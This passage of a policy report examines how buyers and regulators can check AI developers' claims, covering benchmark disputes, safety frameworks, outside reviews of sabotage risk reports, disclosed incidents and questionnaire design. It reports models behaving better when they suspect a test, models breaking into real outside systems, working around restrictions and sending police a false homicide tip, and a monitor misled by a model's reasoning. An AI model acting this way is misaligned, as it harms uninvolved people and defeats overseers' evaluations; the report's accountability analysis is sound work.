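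Epoch's method could not have detected a small overstatement. It tested each model separately, with a standard error of 2 to 3.2 points, so a developer would have had to overstate its score by about 4 to 6 points, or roughly eight to twelve questions, to stand out. Pooling the seven models gives a more sensitive test. If their errors are independent, the average excess of 1.1 points has a standard error of about 1.0, which is compatible with anything from no overstatement to an average of about 3 points.

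An error of that size would hardly matter to a town choosing a chatbot, but it could matter in advertising, where companies compete for first place and the top models are often a point or two apart.

The comparison provides little evidence about the companies' other claims, because it covers only one model from each company on one test, and the developers knew that outsiders could repeat the test cheaply. This resembles the situation in Grossman's theory, where sellers don't lie because buyers can check every claim. A developer that wanted to exaggerate would be safer doing so with a result that nobody else could reproduce.

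Re-running a test also misses any error that affects both runs. If some questions had leaked into a model's training data, the model might do well by remembering the answers, and Epoch would get the same inflated score as the developer. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies and found that none adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests.

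### Which model took the test

Several disputes in 2025 were about scores that came from real tests but did not reflect the product customers received. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved more than 25 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which other models had scored below 2 per cent. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch, which had created FrontierMath with OpenAI's funding, tested it and measured a score of about 10 per cent.

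OpenAI had said in December that the high score required aggressive computing settings. After the release, a staff member said the company had optimised the public version for speed and everyday use. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power, better software around the model or a different selection of problems. Both scores may therefore have been accurate, but a customer who expected the released model to solve a quarter of the problems would have overestimated it.

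Safety figures also depend on the test settings. In a prompt-injection attack, someone gives a model an input designed to get past its safeguards. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers' figures show that attackers given ten tries still succeed about half the time. If every try has the same independent chance of success, that chance is about 7 per cent. A developer could then truthfully report that its safeguards stop about 93 per cent of attempts, or that they fail against about half of attackers who try ten times.

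In April 2025, Meta advertised a second-place ranking for Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena, a public leaderboard where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The ranking was disputed because it belonged to an experimental version that Meta had optimised for conversation and that people could not download. The downloadable version later ranked around 32nd.

Meta's announcement called the tested version experimental, so a careful reader could have spotted the difference. LMArena said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and LMArena tightened its own rules. Meta replied that it experiments with many custom versions, and it denied a separate rumour that it had trained its models on test questions.

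Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) argued that LMArena's rules favoured large companies. It identified 27 model versions that Meta had tested privately before launching Llama 4. A company that tests many versions and publishes only the best score benefits from luck, even if no version is better than the others. For example, if all 27 were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score would average about 20 points too high.

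LMArena disputed some of the paper's statistics and said that any developer could submit as many versions as it wanted. A Google DeepMind researcher objected that the paper had overcounted the company's private tests of one model. Even with equal access, the developer that submits the most versions gains the most from luck. Collecting new votes on the winning version would remove this bias.

Buyers should ask whether the tested version is the one on sale, what settings the developer used, and how many other versions it tried. Without those details, even an accurate score can be a poor guide to the product.

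### Promises to the White House

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House on subjects such as testing models, sharing information about risks and protecting unreleased model weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence on each in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024.

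The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI had the highest, 83 per cent, and Apple the lowest, 13 per cent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average for protecting model weights was 17 per cent, because 11 companies scored zero. The other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) must have averaged about 54 per cent on that commitment.

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that the company had kept its promise, which doesn't show that the company broke it. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. A company could have guarded its weights well without saying so publicly, especially if it feared that the details would help a thief. Some signatories also largely did not develop models, so they had few weights to guard.

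A zero in the study could mean that a company didn't protect its weights, or only that it published no evidence of doing so. Suppose that 12 of the 16 companies protected their weights well, but only five of those published any evidence of it. The study would have given 11 companies a zero, just as it would have if only those five had protected their weights at all.

Public evidence can also overstate what a company does. The researchers relied on the companies' own documents and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. A company could therefore earn a point by publishing a convincing description of a programme for detecting disloyal staff, even if the programme barely existed. The study is good evidence of what companies documented, but it cannot be used to calculate a false-yes rate or an unsupported-yes share.

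Wang and colleagues think companies could probably publish more without harming their security or their business. They recommend that, six months after making commitments, companies report what they have done about each one. Such a report could also show whether a commitment changed what a company did, since a company may commit to something it was already doing.

### A transparency score that fell by a third

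The average score in the Transparency Index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. Wan and colleagues had rewritten many of the indicators and scored several companies for the first time, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, so the fall does not by itself show that developers had become much more secretive.

They had also changed how they collected the information. In 2024 they scored only companies that submitted a report. In 2025 they gathered the information themselves for six companies, and the companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher than those six. Part of the fall in scores may therefore reflect who prepared the reports.

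Changes in individual companies' scores are more informative because new entrants do not affect them. Mistral fell by 37 points, Meta by 29, OpenAI by 14, Google by six, Anthropic by five and Amazon by two. Mistral submitted a report in 2024 but not in 2025, which may explain some of its fall. Meta submitted one in both years, so its fall must be due to the new indicators or less disclosure. Anthropic also stopped submitting a report but lost only five points.

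The clearest evidence of a decline is information that a company once published and then stopped publishing. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy used for training and the resulting carbon emissions, but it disclosed none of these in 2025. This is only one example, but a change in the scoring cannot explain it.

The improvement in the previous edition should be read with the same caution. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, after the researchers began asking companies for reports instead of relying on what was already public. On average, each company released new information on 16.6 of the 100 indicators. Much of the improvement therefore seems to have come from asking companies for information, which is encouraging for regulators designing questionnaires.

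Scores also varied widely between companies in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The three highest scorers sell mainly to other businesses, which may ask for this information before signing a contract. IBM's score shows that a large company can disclose most of the information the index covers, though a developer with more valuable secrets would probably lose more by doing so.

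### Cards that came late or not at all

A missing model card is easy to notice without a scoring system. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to users in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card in August.

Google had described its first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro as experimental, and OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. These explanations may be reasonable, but each company decided for itself whether its release needed a card, much as employers in New York decide whether the hiring law applies to them. A card published three weeks late is also unavailable while many customers are deciding whether to adopt the model.

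### What safety frameworks commit a company to

The wording of a frontier safety framework determines whether anyone can show that the company broke it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest at 8 per cent.

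All 12 developers scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk they would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. If a company promises to keep risk acceptable but never defines the word, outsiders cannot show that it has broken the promise. Most also scored near zero on committing to look for dangers not already on their lists.

The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard. The researchers worked at SaferAI, whose staff had helped write the risk-management framework behind the criteria. A company that matched the best of the 12 documents on every criterion would still score only 54 per cent. Either the whole industry falls well short of good practice, or some criteria require things that nobody yet knows how to do. The researchers say low scores may be natural in such a young field.

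The 54 per cent figure is a fairer benchmark than 100, because at least one competitor has already committed to each practice it includes. On how companies organise responsibility internally, the combined best practice reached 75 per cent, while the median was 20. Developers have less excuse for this gap, since they can appoint a senior risk officer without any new research. Seven of the 12 developers scored zero for involving internal auditors.

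These scores are based on documents, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that practice may differ. A company may have internal auditors that its framework doesn't mention, or it may promise an audit and never hold one. The study is stronger evidence that readers could not hold these companies to account than that the companies were careless.

Some of the companies had also weakened their commitments in later versions. Without a record of what changed and why, outsiders could not easily tell whether a company was making a sensible correction or backing away from a commitment.

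Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, sorted the clauses of OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework by how strongly each pushed the company towards an action. In their terms, the framework "requests" evaluations of some risks but never "demands" one. That finding partly follows from the method, because they reserve "demands" for something nobody can work around, and a voluntary policy that the company can rewrite is unlikely to meet that definition.

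Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive, or someone they name, may reject the recommendations of the company's internal safety group or decide without the group. A board committee oversees these decisions. OpenAI could therefore release a model against the group's advice and still truthfully report that it had followed its framework. A buyer or regulator would learn more by asking what the group recommended and whether the leadership accepted it.

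### Outside reviews of risk reports

Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe in particular ways, such as through sabotage. In sabotage, a model uses its access to an organisation's systems to tamper with them or with the organisation's decisions. An outsider cannot settle such a question by running a benchmark, because much of the evidence is inside the company. Anthropic has let METR read unredacted reports and other internal material, so METR's reviews provide some of the best-documented comparisons between a developer's judgement and an outside one.

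METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR (2026) reached the same conclusion about Opus 4.6, but thought several supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. It also noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic had missed in its alignment assessment, which tests whether a model acts against its developer's intentions. METR suspected there was more to find.

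METR was more critical of Anthropic's argument, which relied on the survey of 16 employees, that Opus 4.6 would not cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low based on the report's evidence alone. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the danger from AI that greatly speeds up AI research without fully automating it. Anthropic prepared changes to the report, but METR still found in its updated review that the conclusion lacked adequate support.

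In all three reviews METR accepted the developer's conclusion, even where it found serious faults in the reasoning. This gives only limited reassurance about Anthropic's judgement, because METR relied partly on Opus 4.6's uneventful record in public use, and good luck can produce the same record. Even if each of three models had a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, which is not a very low risk, there would be an 86 per cent chance that none of them did.

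Evidence from public use also comes too late to justify the decision to release a model. A regulator assessing whether a company's reasoning was sound at the time of release should judge it by what the company knew then, separately from how things turned out.

Anthropic also redacts passages from the public version that could help someone misuse a model or would reveal commercial secrets, and it asks the reviewers who see the full version whether the redactions are appropriate. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came out of a pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In it, METR stated that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. With such a statement, the public can learn whether the missing text matters without learning what it contained.

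However, outside review is not automatic. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 report, the blogger thezvi noted that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an external review but had not done so. He thought it should request one next time.

### When the model suspects a test

On sabotage by Opus 4.6, METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly over whether the model behaved naturally during the tests. The model sometimes reasoned about whether someone was evaluating it, and it generally behaved better when it thought so. According to Upstox, an Indian brokerage that publishes news, Anthropic called the effect moderate. The company did not think the effect was hiding important problems, because it had improved its tests, examined the model's internal workings and watched the model's behaviour in pilot use. METR thought the effect might have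 weakened the results and recommended a deeper investigation.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of real tasks but never when it suspects a test, which happens in 80 per cent of evaluations. The developer will observe misbehaviour in only 2 per cent of evaluations. Even if it reports that figure honestly, a customer who relies on it will underestimate the rate of misbehaviour fivefold.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 per cent of evaluations and suspects it is being tested in 80 per cent. If the developer reported both figures, readers could roughly correct the misbehaviour rate. Assuming all the misbehaviour occurred in the 20 per cent of evaluations where the model suspected nothing, the true rate is 2 divided by 20, or 10 per cent. The correction would be less exact in practice because a model does not always write down its suspicions.

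Making a test more realistic helps, but a developer can't ethically stage a real attack on a real company. Anthropic faced this problem in September 2026 when it simulated an earlier incident in which its model Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real systems. Two newer models behaved harmfully in the simulation substantially less often than Mythos 5 had. When they did, they had always first stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic was cautious about predicting their real-world behavior from these results.

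### Incidents that developers found themselves

The original incident was one of three that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026. Its models had broken into outsiders' computer systems during security exercises. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model wrote and did.

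Anthropic's July account left out a fourth incident, which the company discovered in August while assembling transcripts for METR to examine. The incident was in a set of transcripts that its earlier search had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, of which an automatic filter passed 9.2 million to Claude for closer review. It found no further cases of similar or greater severity.

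Anthropic, not METR, found the fourth incident, but it might have found it later or not at all if it hadn't had to prepare material for an outside investigator. The wider search is much better evidence than the first search, although it also relied on a Claude model to judge the behaviour of other Claude models. Anthropic found that one of its newer monitoring methods would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

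The company also changed its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures and said the models appeared to believe their targets were part of a simulation. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had tended to disregard or misread evidence that the targets were real. It acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on what the model had written. Both corrections made the company look worse, which is some evidence of its good faith. They also show why a report made soon after an incident may be less reliable than a later one.

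The fourth incident, in January 2026, involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic's sabotage report on that model followed in February and METR's review in March, but neither organisation knew about the incident when it judged the risk. METR was right to suspect undetected problems, though it was writing about minor misbehaviour in the tests and this was a real break-in.

The UK's AI Security Institute, an outside tester, found further problems with Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the institute saw the model go beyond its instructions in nine of 43 runs of a security exercise, with effects on real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately connected the exercise to the internet, and the safeguards Anthropic normally puts on its public models were off, so the rate is little evidence about ordinary use.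 Developers still need to know about this kind of behaviour before release. Anthropic's own pre-release audits had not warned it of misbehaviour as severe as that in the four incidents the company found itself.

In October, Anthropic described less serious cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Its models had, for example, exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server and worked around restrictions on paid data. In another case, the company had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model submitted a false tip on a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. Its instructions prohibited several actions, such as creating accounts and entering personal data, but not submitting forms.

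A Claude model sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip on 18 July, and Anthropic did not discover it until 28 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Accounts differ on whether the company told the police on 7 or 8 October. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident unacceptable. Most of the delay was in detection, which took 72 days, while notification took another nine or ten.

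If a city had asked Anthropic in August whether its models had ever sent false information to a public body, an employee could have sincerely answered no and been wrong. Better monitoring might have prevented that mistake.

Outsiders were unlikely to discover the false tip on their own. Police did not know about it until Anthropic contacted them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam. This case is one of the better arguments for requiring developers to report on themselves, because the police had the tip on file but had no reason to look for it.

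Readers have less evidence for judging Anthropic's statement that the cases had minimal real-world impact. Anthropic withheld the organisations' names and some details, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The Philadelphia police identified themselves, and their account partly supports Anthropic's, since they had not forwarded the tip to investigators and saw no sign of a breach. They still considered it serious that an AI system had posed as someone with knowledge of a murder.

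Anthropic appears in so many of these examples partly because it publishes so much. Fortune notes that OpenAI released six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models in September 2026. Google was slower to disclose in at least one case. Bot Mutiny relays a report in The Verge that Google's Gemini guessed its way into the websites of three real companies during a security test in May. According to that report, Google disclosed this only after the Wall Street Journal approached it. Google said that the model had stopped each time.

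In August 2026, a buyer who counted each company's published incidents could have concluded from these cases that Google's models were safer than Anthropic's, because Google's incident was not yet public. Counting published incidents favors developers that don't look for incidents or don't publish them. A buyer can make a fairer comparison by also asking each developer how many transcripts it searched and what its search could have missed.

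## Writing questions whose answers can be checked

Questions about controls should also ask how much work the developer did. A developer can truthfully answer yes to "Do you test models adversarially before release?" if one engineer tried a few attacks on last year's model, found a serious fault and left it unfixed. An auditor could hardly prove the answer wrong, because almost any test would make it true.

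A buyer or regulator can write a better question by working in this order:

1. Name the decision that the answers will inform.
2. List the facts that would change it.
3. Ask for those facts and leave out the rest.
4. Say what evidence counts.
5. Say who must answer.
6. Set a date when the answer expires.

### From the decision to the facts

Suppose a town wants a chatbot to answer questions about housing benefit. It can buy the chatbot with access to residents' records, buy it without that access, or not buy it. Officials should list these options before writing their questions, because "Is this chatbot safe?" is too broad to help them choose.

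Next they list the facts that would change their choice. Their main worry is that someone will trick the chatbot into revealing another resident's record. They would refuse the connection if nobody had tested the version on sale for this, if the testers had barely tried, or if the testers had found a trick that still works. They leave out the size of the developer's safety team because it wouldn't change their decision.

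Officials should also set their requirements before they see any answers and become attached to a product. This town will connect the chatbot only if testers have spent at least 40 hours attacking the version on sale and every known fault that exposes records has been fixed. The 40-hour minimum is a judgement, and a more cautious town might choose 200.

### Six questions in place of one

The town first asks which version the developer tested, and whether it is the one on sale, with the same filters and instructions. This guards against the developer reporting results from a different model than the one it sells, which was the problem in the dispute over Llama 4 Maverick's ranking. A company that labels its versions can answer in minutes, but it has to answer again after each update.

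The second question is who did the testing, who employed them, and whether they had helped build the system. Outside testers have less reason to be lenient, though a company's own staff may know better where to look for problems. The question is easy for the developer to answer, since it can give job titles instead of names.

The town then asks how long the testing took, with people's hours and automated attacks reported separately. Software can run thousands of attacks overnight, so a count of attacks alone could make a trivial script look thorough. Some developers will have no time records and will have to give an estimate, which they should label as one.

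The question about what the testers found is the most informative, but also the riskiest to answer, because the answer may embarrass the developer or help an attacker. The town wants the number of attacks tried, the number that exposed a record, and a description of the worst result.

For each serious fault, the town asks whether the developer fixed it, when, and whether anyone repeated the attack afterwards, because a fix that nobody has retested may not work. To answer, the developer has to track every fault until someone closes it. This is a lot of work for a small team, but the team should probably do it anyway.

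Finally, the town asks for the title, date and page of the document that supports each answer. An auditor can then compare the answers with the documents, although these references add no information about the chatbot itself. The developer has to keep each document and may need to remove secrets before showing it to anyone.

Two developers that both answered yes to the original question might answer the new ones like this:

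| Question | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested | 3.1 (3.4 is on sale) | 3.4, as sold |
| Testers | Two of its own engineers | Three people from an outside firm |
| Effort | 6 hours, 40 attacks | 120 hours, 2,000 attacks |
| Findings | 1 attack exposed a record | 30 attacks exposed records, through 4 faults |
| Fixes | Fixed, not retested | 3 faults fixed and retested, 1 still open |
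| Document | None | Test report, 9 October 2026 |

A buyer who only counted successful attacks would choose A. Under the town's limits, neither chatbot can have the connection yet, because A has not tested the version on sale and B has an unfixed fault. B could qualify by fixing it, but A would have to start its testing again. In the meantime, the town could buy B's chatbot without the connection.

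The OECD's current Hiroshima form has boxes for internal red teaming, independent red teaming and adversarial testing, but no fields beside them for the version tested, the hours spent or the findings. That may be reasonable for a form that covers a whole organisation with many models. But the town could not make its decision from this form, because both A and B could tick the adversarial testing box.

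### Evidence, respondents and expiry dates

After scoring the White House commitments, Wang and colleagues recommended that a commitment specify its goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. A question also needs to specify its goal and the evidence that would support the answer. The town might accept a report written at the time of the test, a log of the attacks or an entry in the developer's fault tracker, but it would not accept a testing policy or a summary that the sales team wrote for the bid.

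The town should also say how to answer when a control is only partly in place, as the Pentagon did in its scoring rules. For example, a developer that has tested attacks on the chatbot in English but not in Spanish could answer separately for each language. The form should also accept "we don't know" as an answer.

The person who ran the tests or keeps the records should answer, even if a more senior person signs the form. *Antecedents of survey response bias in business‐to‐business services* compared how much clients of a large services company said they used its services with how much they actually did. Reports from lower-level managers, who were more involved with the service, were less biased.

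A respondent can be too junior to answer a question. A junior tester, for example, may not know what happened to a fault after she reported it. *International Data on Measuring Management Practices* (Bloom, Lemos and colleagues, 2016) describes two large surveys of how firms run their factories. The respondents were plant managers, chosen because they were senior enough to have an overview but still close to daily operations.

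Even well-placed people disagree, as when two managers at each of about 500 American plants completed the same form and their scores had a correlation of only 0.5. Bloom and colleagues infer that about half of the variation in scores was error. If the two managers' errors were independent, averaging their scores would cut error to about a third of the variation. A second respondent is therefore useful for questions of judgement, such as whether the testing was adequate, but the record is a better source for the date of a test.

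The town sets the answers to expire after six months, or sooner if the developer changes the model, its filters or the data it can access. A shorter period would keep the answers more current, but a developer that updates its chatbot every month could spend a lot of time on forms. The town can reduce that work by asking at each update only which answers have changed and which attacks testers have repeated on the new version. It should treat an expired answer as blank.

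### How yes/no questions, scales and open text fail

A yes-or-no question can't record differences of degree. Wang and colleagues used yes-or-no indicators because narrow criteria leave scorers less room for judgement, and they split the White House commitment on red teaming into three indicators: internal testing, external testing and coverage of the listed risks. They acknowledge that such indicators can leave out valuable information. The format works best for facts with only two possible states, such as whether anyone repeated an attack after the fix.

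A graded scale records degree, but people use the same numbers differently. If the town asked how thorough the testing was from 1 to 5, A's engineers might sincerely choose 4 because they had tested for six hours, longer than ever before. In a World Bank working paper, Islam and Rodriguez Meza note that firms' ratings of their business environment sometimes conflict with their answers about what they experienced over a set period. The town could describe what each number means, for instance by reserving 4 for at least 100 hours of testing on the version for sale. An auditor could then check the grade, although a developer that falls between two levels will probably round up.

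Open-text questions let a developer explain something the town did not foresee, but also let the developer choose what to address. Many vendors completing the FactSheet named a performance metric without giving a result. Open answers also take longer to read and are harder to compare.

Bloom and colleagues made open questions work by having trained interviewers ask them. The interviewers spoke with managers by telephone for about 45 minutes, asked how they monitored production, and kept asking for examples until they could score the factory from 1 to 5. The managers did not know that anyone was scoring them, and the interviewers had not been told how well the firm was performing.

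Each interview cost $400 to $500, while the fixed-answer form the researchers designed with the US Census Bureau cost about $35 per response. The researchers consider the interviews more accurate, though they did not reach this view by checking both methods against what the factories did.

At those prices, $20,000 would pay for 40 to 50 interviews or about 570 forms. The form was cheap partly because the cost of designing it was spread over the 35,000 plants that completed it. A regulator with 12 frontier developers to question would save much less by using a form, and would probably do better to interview them. A regulator with thousands of chatbot vendors to question needs the form, perhaps with interviews for a few.

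### Asking about tests that do not exist

A buyer can also include an item that nobody could truthfully claim, to learn how readily respondents say yes. In a study reported in *The Over-Claiming Technique*, Paulhus, Harms and colleagues (2003) asked 137 students how familiar they were with 150 people, events, products and other items, 30 of which the researchers had invented. The students claimed at least some familiarity with 44 per cent of the real items and 25 per cent of the invented ones.

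The scoring uses both figures. If two students each claim to know 60 per cent of the real items, but one claims 10 per cent of the invented items and the other 50 per cent, the first is much better at telling real items from invented ones and probably knows more. The second is readier to say yes whatever the item. Students who were readier to say yes also tended to rate their intelligence higher than their IQ scores justified, but the association was modest (a standardised coefficient of 0.25), so the score is weak evidence about any one person.

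The town could give developers a list of ten tests, two of them invented, and ask which ones they had run. If a developer ticked an invented test, the town would know that answer was wrong without inspecting any records. This would not prove that the developer had lied, because it might have mistaken the invented name for another term for a test it had run. The students also claimed a quarter of the invented items, even though they had nothing to gain. The sensible response is to ask the developer for records of the other tests it ticked.

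The town can use the technique without deceiving anyone. In a second study, Paulhus and colleagues warned some of the 239 students that certain items did not exist, and those students over-claimed less. Calsyn, Kelemen and colleagues (2001) found the same in *Reducing Overclaiming in Needs Assessment Studies an Experimental Comparison* when they warned people that a list of agencies included fake ones.

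In a third study, Paulhus and colleagues warned all 76 students about the invented items and asked them to answer one set of questions honestly and another to make the best possible impression. Despite the warning, the students over-claimed more when trying to impress. A developer bidding for a contract has much the same incentive.

A careful liar can also avoid the invented tests and claim only real ones. Invented tests would soon stop working in a questionnaire that buyers reuse, since vendors could warn each other about them. There seems to be no published trial of the technique on companies describing their own controls. A regulator could run one by adding invented tests to its form and checking whether the developers that ticked them had made more false claims about real tests than the other developers had.

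### Grading described companies on the same scale

Anchoring vignettes address a different problem, that honest respondents mean different things by the same grade. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, King, Murray and colleagues (2004) asked people to grade themselves and then several imaginary people, each described in a few sentences, on the same scale. Everyone read the same descriptions, so differences in the grades they gave the imaginary people show how strictly each respondent uses the scale.

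For adversarial testing, the town could describe three companies. At company P, one tester attacks the chatbot for an afternoon. At Q, two testers attack it for a week, and at R, five testers attack it for six weeks. Each developer would grade the thoroughness of its own testing from 1 to 10 and then grade P, Q and R.

The town replaces each developer's own grade with a number from 1 to 7 that shows where the grade falls relative to those of the three companies, P, Q and R. A developer gets 1 if it graded itself below P, 2 if equal to P, 3 if between P and Q, 4 if equal to Q, 5 if between Q and R, 6 if equal to R, and 7 if above R.

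| | Own grade | Grade for P | Grade for Q | Grade for R | Recoded position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 7 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 3 |
| Developer B | 5 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 5 |

A gives itself a higher grade than B gives itself, but A grades generously and places itself below the company that tested for a week, while B places itself above that company. The recoding therefore reverses their order. If a developer gave the same grade to itself, Q and R, the town could say only that the developer's position was from 4 to 6.

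King and colleagues found a reversal like this when they asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents reported more say than the Mexicans did. But 40 per cent of the Chinese respondents also rated their own say below that of an imaginary man who could not vote and suffered in silence, and after the correction the Mexicans ranked higher. The researchers had no independent measure of each person's influence, but the corrected order fits with Mexican voters having recently removed their ruling party in a free election.

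The method assumes that respondents understand the descriptions in the same way and as points on a single scale. If company Q used its own staff and company R used outsiders, for example, one developer might grade the companies on effort and another on independence. The method also assumes that respondents apply the same standard to themselves as to the imaginary companies.

A developer that wants a contract can easily violate the second assumption. If A lowered its grade for Q from 8 to 6, its recoded position would rise from 3 to 5, level with B, even though the grade it gave itself had not changed. Vignettes can therefore correct for honest differences in standards but not for strategic reporting. A buyer also doesn't need them when it can ask for the facts, as the town can by asking how many hours of testing were done. They would be more useful in a confidential survey about something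 harder to count, such as how freely staff can object to a release.

Researchers have used vignettes in surveys of businesses, though not for this purpose. *Challenges to Small and Medium-size Businesses in Myanmar* used them to ask firms in Yangon about access to credit, public services and electricity, and found some significant differences in how groups of respondents used the scale. Those firms were grading obstacles around them, and a firm grading its own controls has more reason to inflate the grade.

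### Gaming, burden and security

Precise questions encourage developers to tailor their answers to the rubric. Once vendors know that the town wants 40 hours of testing, some will run 40 hours of easy attacks. That is still an improvement if they would otherwise have run six, but it makes the number less informative. Bloom and colleagues avoided this problem by not showing managers the scoring grid. A town can't fairly hide a requirement that decides who wins a contract, but it can withhold which records it will ask to see. It can also ask what the testers would have tried next with another week, which is harder to answer well if they did not try much.

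Detailed questions also burden small firms more in proportion to their size. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue the same about conflicting rules across countries. They propose a standard, machine-readable record with a version number that developers could reuse, but have not shown how much work it would save. A shared record could hold the version tested and the date, but the town would still have to ask its own question about residents' records. The OECD's form includes an optional question about the staff time and expense of compliance, so regulators may eventually have some figures on the burden.

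Asking fewer questions is the simplest way to reduce the work, but a short form can produce different answers from a long one. *Do long and short innovation survey forms yield comparable results?* (Hoskens and Debackere, 2024) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 2,148 small Belgian firms a nine-question or 41-question form about innovation. The response rate was 72 per cent for the short form and 54 per cent for the long one. Among the firms that responded, 33 per cent of those given the short form reported a product innovation, compared with 16 per cent of those given the long one.

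The difference in response rates could explain that gap only if about 84 per cent of the extra firms that answered the short form were product innovators, which is implausible. Hoskens and Debackere attribute the gap to the length of the form. But the long form also defined each type of innovation just before asking about it, while the short form gave only one general definition, which may explain part of the gap. Nobody checked which form's answers were more accurate. *Measuring Firm-Level Innovation Using Short Questionnaires* (Cirera and Muzi, 2016) found that a small set of questions in a general survey tended to overestimate innovation.

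A regulator should therefore shorten a form by dropping whole subjects that would not affect its decision, and keep the definitions for the rest. If the town had already decided not to connect the chatbot to residents' records, it could drop the questions about attacks on those records.

Detailed answers can also expose security weaknesses. If B published the wording of an attack that still worked, anyone could use it. B can instead put the wording in a confidential annex that only the town's security officer reads, and state on the public form that one serious fault was still unfixed on 9 October. If public-records law might force the town to release the annex, the officer may be able to read it on B's premises without taking a copy, though the town should get legal advice first.

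The public cannot check a confidential annex, so the form should list what the annex covers and who has read it. The OECD's form lets a company tick "protected information sharing" as a way it shares the results of risk evaluations. The company also has to describe how it shares them and with whom, but it doesn't have to say whether the recipients found anything wrong.

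## Choosing who verifies the answers and how

A town that reads a developer's confidential annex still sees only what the developer chose to include. To learn more, the town needs someone to examine the chatbot or the records behind the answers, and that person's report may depend on who hired them.

The strongest evidence on how to choose a verifier comes from outside AI, from studies of polluting factories in India, air monitors in China and taxpayers in Denmark.

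### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has required yearly pollution audits of its dirtier factories since 1996. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested whether a different arrangement would produce more truthful reports.

Their two-year experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random 240 kept the old system. For the other 233, the researchers made four changes:

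1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the measurements. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

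Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for particles in their smoke, but 59 per cent of the repeat measurements exceeded it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the repeat measurements. Honest measurement would not produce such a cluster just below the limit. The price of an audit, 24,000 rupees, was also less than a proper one cost, so some auditors had probably not taken all the readings they reported.

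Across all pollutants, 44.3 per cent of repeat readings broke a limit, but only 15.5 per cent of the auditors' readings did. So the auditors must have passed at least 65 per cent of the violations, which is equivalent to a false-yes rate. For the plants under the new system, the same calculation gives 14 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and passed fewer readings under the new one, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest firms.

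The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, cut their emissions. The share of readings within the limits barely rose.

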